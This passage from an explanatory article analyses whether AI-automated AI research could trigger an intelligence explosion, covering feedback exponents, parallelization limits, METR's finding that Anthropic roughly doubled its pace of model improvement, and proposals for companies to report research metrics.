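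However, both models let training times fall without limit, so they cannot show whether a singularity would still occur if training runs had a minimum length. Forethought notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies cannot split training across enough chips. It also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. These shorten the effective rounds, although Ord's doubt about short loops applies to them too.

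### How much research can run at once

In Jones's equation, doubling research effort always multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, however many researchers there already are, so a large enough workforce can shorten any round. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement, and might need several rounds of this.

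Trammell proposes that useful research effort equals the number of researchers or the number who can usefully work at the same time, whichever is smaller. He calls the means of raising the second number "parallelization technology." One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make any single experiment faster. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AIs could do this much better than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. He therefore expects a large one-time increase in the limit, but a workforce that keeps growing fast enough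 would eventually reach the new limit too.

He distinguishes three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, it makes no difference and the usual models hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

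A version of Jones's equation illustrates these cases. Let λ and β both be 1, and let the AI workforce grow in proportion to A^2, because better software makes AI researchers cheaper and more able. The workforce starts at the limit, and A initially grows at 100 per cent a year.

| Limit on useful researchers rises as | Exponent p | Course |
|---|---|---|
| A^2 or faster | 2 | singularity after 1 year |
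| A^1.5 | 1.5 | singularity after 2 years |
| A | 1 | steady growth at 100 per cent a year |

If the limit rose even more slowly than A, growth would fizzle. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion from better software alone, but an r above 1 no longer ensures one. This is because he thinks that, in the period the historical data cover, a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than a shortage of ways to use them.

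Trammell's limit is less strict than a permanent minimum for the round length T_n, which rules out a singularity. Better tools can keep raising his limit, so a singularity remains possible in his model. The limit also applies only to the number of researchers. Each AI system could develop better judgement about what to try, and companies could make their AI researchers more varied. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

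Hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. Since every group starts from the same point, the experiment would also distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But it would measure the limit only for one generation of agents on one small problem, so researchers would have to repeat it as the agents improved to tell the three cases apart.

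### What measurements of p can show

The integral test shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. For any continuous, positive f, a system takes a finite time to grow from 1 to a million, for example, so whether it reaches a singularity depends entirely on the values of f above a million.

Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how quickly and how far generation times could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The elasticity near the present level also determines how the next few doublings go, which may matter more to a regulator than whether the curve has an asymptote.

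The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Progress can be measured by A or by its logarithm, B = ln A. B's rate of change is A's rate of change divided by A, so the same progress follows a different growth equation on each scale.

| dA/dt | dB/dt | Course of A | Course of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | steady growth | straight line |
| A ln A | B | double exponential | steady growth |
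| A(ln A)^2 | B^2 | singularity | singularity |
| A^2 | e^B | singularity | singularity |

The scale used to measure A can change whether its growth is super-exponential, but it cannot change whether or when A reaches a singularity. If A passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm.

An exponent measured on the wrong scale could badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose dA/dt = A^1.5 and B = ln A. Then dB/dt = e^(B/2), and a 1 per cent rise in B raises dB/dt by about B/2 per cent. That elasticity is below 1 until A reaches about 7.4. Researchers who tracked B from A = 2 to A = 7 would find diminishing returns and might forecast that growth will fizzle out, although both A and B are heading for a singularity.

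The rule fails when one measure, such as the mean time between failures, can become infinite while another, such as the share of tasks a system gets right, stays finite. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite for a system that was still poor at learning from few examples or at original work. Even unlimited computing efficiency might not help with tasks that have no automatic way to check the answers.

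### Fast growth without a singularity

Whether a system reaches a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it improves at any level people care about. With dA/dt = e^A and time in years, capability one second before it becomes infinite is still only about 17. In another of Ord's examples, which is slower still, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This meets both conditions of his theorem, but the singularity comes after about 100 years, and capability has risen by just 69 points after 50. By contrast, the system that multiplied its capability by 2^A in every round had no singularity, yet its capability reached a 620-digit number in 25 months.

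In realistic cases, generation time is mainly useful for showing when a continuous equation stops being a good approximation, which happens once capability changes a great deal within a single round. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years. If capability follows a power law that starts at threefold yearly growth and reaches a singularity at six years, it is doubling every three months by about two years and four months before the singularity, when it has risen about 450-fold. If a round still took three months, the equation would overstate growth from about then on, though it could still be roughly right about the 450-fold rise.

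Growth can cause trouble without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human research, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to it.

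## How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, so the feedback loop exists. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with staff, computing and every other outside input held fixed. This is a weaker condition than a singularity, because it only has to hold near the present level of capability. In September 2026 they estimated that the loop was still too weak to meet this condition. Less than two months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These findings are compatible, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace.

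### Multiplying along the paths

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a graph. An arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps produce the second, and the number on the arrow is an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of the numbers along it. The total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all paths that lead from a technology back to its own speed of improvement.

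In the basic model, A is the efficiency of the training algorithms and C is the capability of the models they produce (elsewhere, A is capability). A affects its own growth rate, dA/dt, in two ways. It has a direct effect, because the algorithms researchers already have make the next ones easier or harder to find. It also has an effect through C, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which then do more of the research.

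Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A speeds up research by 0.4 per cent directly. It also raises C by 5 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in C speeds up research by 0.1 per cent, which adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per cent. The total, 0.9, is the feedback exponent p at the present level. Since p is below 1, the growth rate would fall if outside inputs stopped growing. If each 1 per cent rise in C sped up research by 0.15 per cent instead, p would be 1.15 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

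To get a condition they can measure, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the sum. Let u be the elasticity of research effort with respect to C, and v the elasticity of C with respect to A. With Jones's λ and β, the direct path is 1 - β and the path through the models is λuv. The total is above 1 if λuv is greater than β, which for positive β is the same as

r × u × v > 1

where r is λ/β, the returns to research effort.

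### Fifteen per cent needed, nine achieved

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and define C as e raised to the index, so u is roughly the percentage rise in research effort per index point.

They set v to 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' scores to the logarithm of their training computing. The index rises by about 4.5 points when training computing doubles, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect. They set r to 1 because software efficiency, company staff and computing for experiments have all grown about threefold a year. The condition is then u > 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

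Nobody has measured u, so it is inferred from a staff survey. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released that month, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives a u of ln 4/16, or about 9 per cent a point. The product r × u × v is then 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

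The survey is weak evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it polled 130 research employees in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, but Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The respondents were also rating Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR objected to the sample size and the coarse questions, and said that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

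The amount of code engineers write gives a second estimate. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July 2026 note, METR calculated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the new code is as good as the old, output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. That is between 6 and 7 per cent a point. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

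The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Needed per point | Achieved per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| r is 1.89, the central estimate for language models | 8% | 9% |
| software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| AI only doubled researchers' output | 15% | 4% |
| labour is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

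Each of these alternatives is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues list a published estimate of tenfold yearly growth in efficiency for the whole process of building a model. They also mention OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold. The last row allows for the fact that research also needs computing, which more productive engineers don't supply.

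The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may raise productivity by more per point. If productivity rose only 1.2-fold over the first eight points, it must have risen by about 15 per cent a point over the last eight to reach fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues write that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calibration, so theirs is not an independent estimate.

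### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks instead at how fast the models improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

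The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included recent internal models.

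Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the company meets it when two things are true:

- it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research
- the automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs

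In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had met the acceleration threshold. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, writing earlier that week in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy also counts expected progress, Anthropic could meet the threshold before it observes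 a doubling.

The threshold concerns the speed of progress, not the exponent, so a company whose research permanently ran at twice its old pace would meet it.

### How a weak loop can double the pace

Let x be the product r × u × v. Suppose that staff and computing grow steadily and would, without any help from AI, raise the capabilities index by 10 points a year. The more capable models add to research effort, which brings another 10x points. Those points add to research effort in turn and bring 10x² more, and so on. If x is below 1, the series has a finite total, and the index eventually rises at

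10/(1 - x) points a year

With x = 0.5, that is 20 points, twice the old pace. With Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56, it is about 2.3 times. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of x from 0.23 to 0.67. So METR's doubling is about what we would expect if the loop is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The growth would still depend on outside inputs, and would slow down if staff and computing stopped growing.

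A stronger feedback loop would fit the same observation, because the formula describes the pace only after it has settled, and a system with x above 1 would also double its pace as it sped up. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If x is 0.5, the acceleration would not compound for long, because each further gain in speed would be smaller than the last.

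Outside inputs make it hard to infer the strength of the feedback loop from the pace of progress. The exponent p describes how the speed of improvement responds to better AI with everything else held fixed, but a growing company's other inputs change too. If a company's speed of improvement quadruples while its software becomes twice as efficient, p appears to be 2. But if new staff and computers would have doubled its speed anyway, feedback explains only the other doubling, and p is 1. If a new training method that people invented added a further 25 per cent, p is about 0.7.

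Steady growth in staff and computing would not by itself cause an acceleration, but the money behind them has been growing faster each year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the leading companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 so far. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain what it saw at Anthropic. Even if AI assistance explains most of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, p need not be above 1, because a loop with x well below 1 could produce the whole effect.

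METR thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One candidate is the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without any feedback.

The rising share of work that companies give to AI also makes the feedback harder to measure. Part of the recent rise came from better models, which is feedback, but part may have come from staff learning to delegate work that existing models could already do. Such delegation speeds up research even if the models don't improve, and the gains end once staff have handed over all the work they can.

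### Growth spurts

Even if the total is above 1 today, it may not stay above 1. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve slow it down.

Suppose that a training run uses 100 units of computing, of which AI can reduce only 90. AI halves the 90 in a year, and each later halving takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The efficiency of that part would become infinite after four years. But the efficiency of the whole run grows at 60 per cent a year during the first halving, 70 during the second and 76 during the third, then at 73, 63 and 49 over the next three. A researcher who measured only the first three halvings would see growth accelerating. In practice the slowdown would come sooner, because models that improve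 more slowly would also give less help with the next halving.

A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has a low ceiling. If the programs that run calculations on a company's chips already use half the chips' capacity, AI can at most double the programs' efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

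Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Gains were much harder to find on NanoGPT, which human contributors had already spent a long time speeding up. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive.

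AI is weaker at other parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems to work on. If progress depends mainly on such choices, people limit how fast it can go.

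Anthropic argues that AI progress mostly doesn't depend on major new ideas. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which AI does well. Anthropic also reports success on a more open problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent for about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So AI can do far more than tidy up code, but nobody has yet shown that it can choose the direction of research.

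### Narrow and broad acceleration

Only the abilities that improve AI are part of the feedback loop, so Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow capability, which finds better algorithms, from the broad capability that matters to the rest of the economy. The broad capability depends on the algorithms but doesn't feed back into them.

Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms continue to raise it by enough. Suppose the total feedback is 1.2, so the algorithms improve at a rising rate. But each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also weakens the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3 per cent, perhaps because good data are scarce outside coding and mathematics. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9, so its growth rate falls while the algorithms improve faster and faster. This gap in growth rates may not last. Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow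 system might discover, for example, an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

METR's results of 20 November show a gap of this kind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon measurements. Before these results, Anthropic put the horizon's doubling time at about four months, down from seven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new results show that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

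These tasks matter to the loop because designing a good test is part of AI research. If finding better algorithms turns out to require judgement, a narrow acceleration would be only temporary. Anthropic has some evidence that judgement is improving. It took 129 research sessions and had models suggest a next step at a point where the person had chosen badly. A separate model rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the person's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But Anthropic deliberately picked the researchers' bad choices, so 64 per cent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do.

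### What companies would have to publish

Several measurements would help to separate feedback from the other causes of faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for most of them.

| Measurement | Causes it would separate | Public figures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| computing used to train each model | larger training runs and better algorithms | few since 2024 |
| spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | growing inputs and feedback | rough estimates for the first two, none for AI labour |
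| researchers' output with older and newer models | better models and wider use of existing ones | none |
| share of technical advances that AI produced | work that drives progress and work that doesn't | none, though Anthropic publishes AI's share of tasks |

The third would measure u directly. A company could give randomly chosen teams an older or a newer model, with the same computing budget, and compare what they achieve. METR's trials with programmers show how hard this is. METR reported in February 2026 that developers took 19 per cent longer with AI in early 2025. In a later trial, developers returning from the first took 18 per cent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The true gain could be much higher for the people and tasks that dropped out of the trial. With errors that large, a company could not tell a gain of 9 per cent from one of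 15 per cent. Comparing models ten points apart would make the difference clearer, because output would rise about 2.4-fold at 9 per cent a point and 4.7-fold at the threshold.

Anthropic has some of the other figures. According to Mowshowitz, it gave METR access to training compute in each area of work, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this conclusion because the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

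Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to regulators and independent auditors, without disclosing them to competitors. But access may not be enough. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain what it meant.
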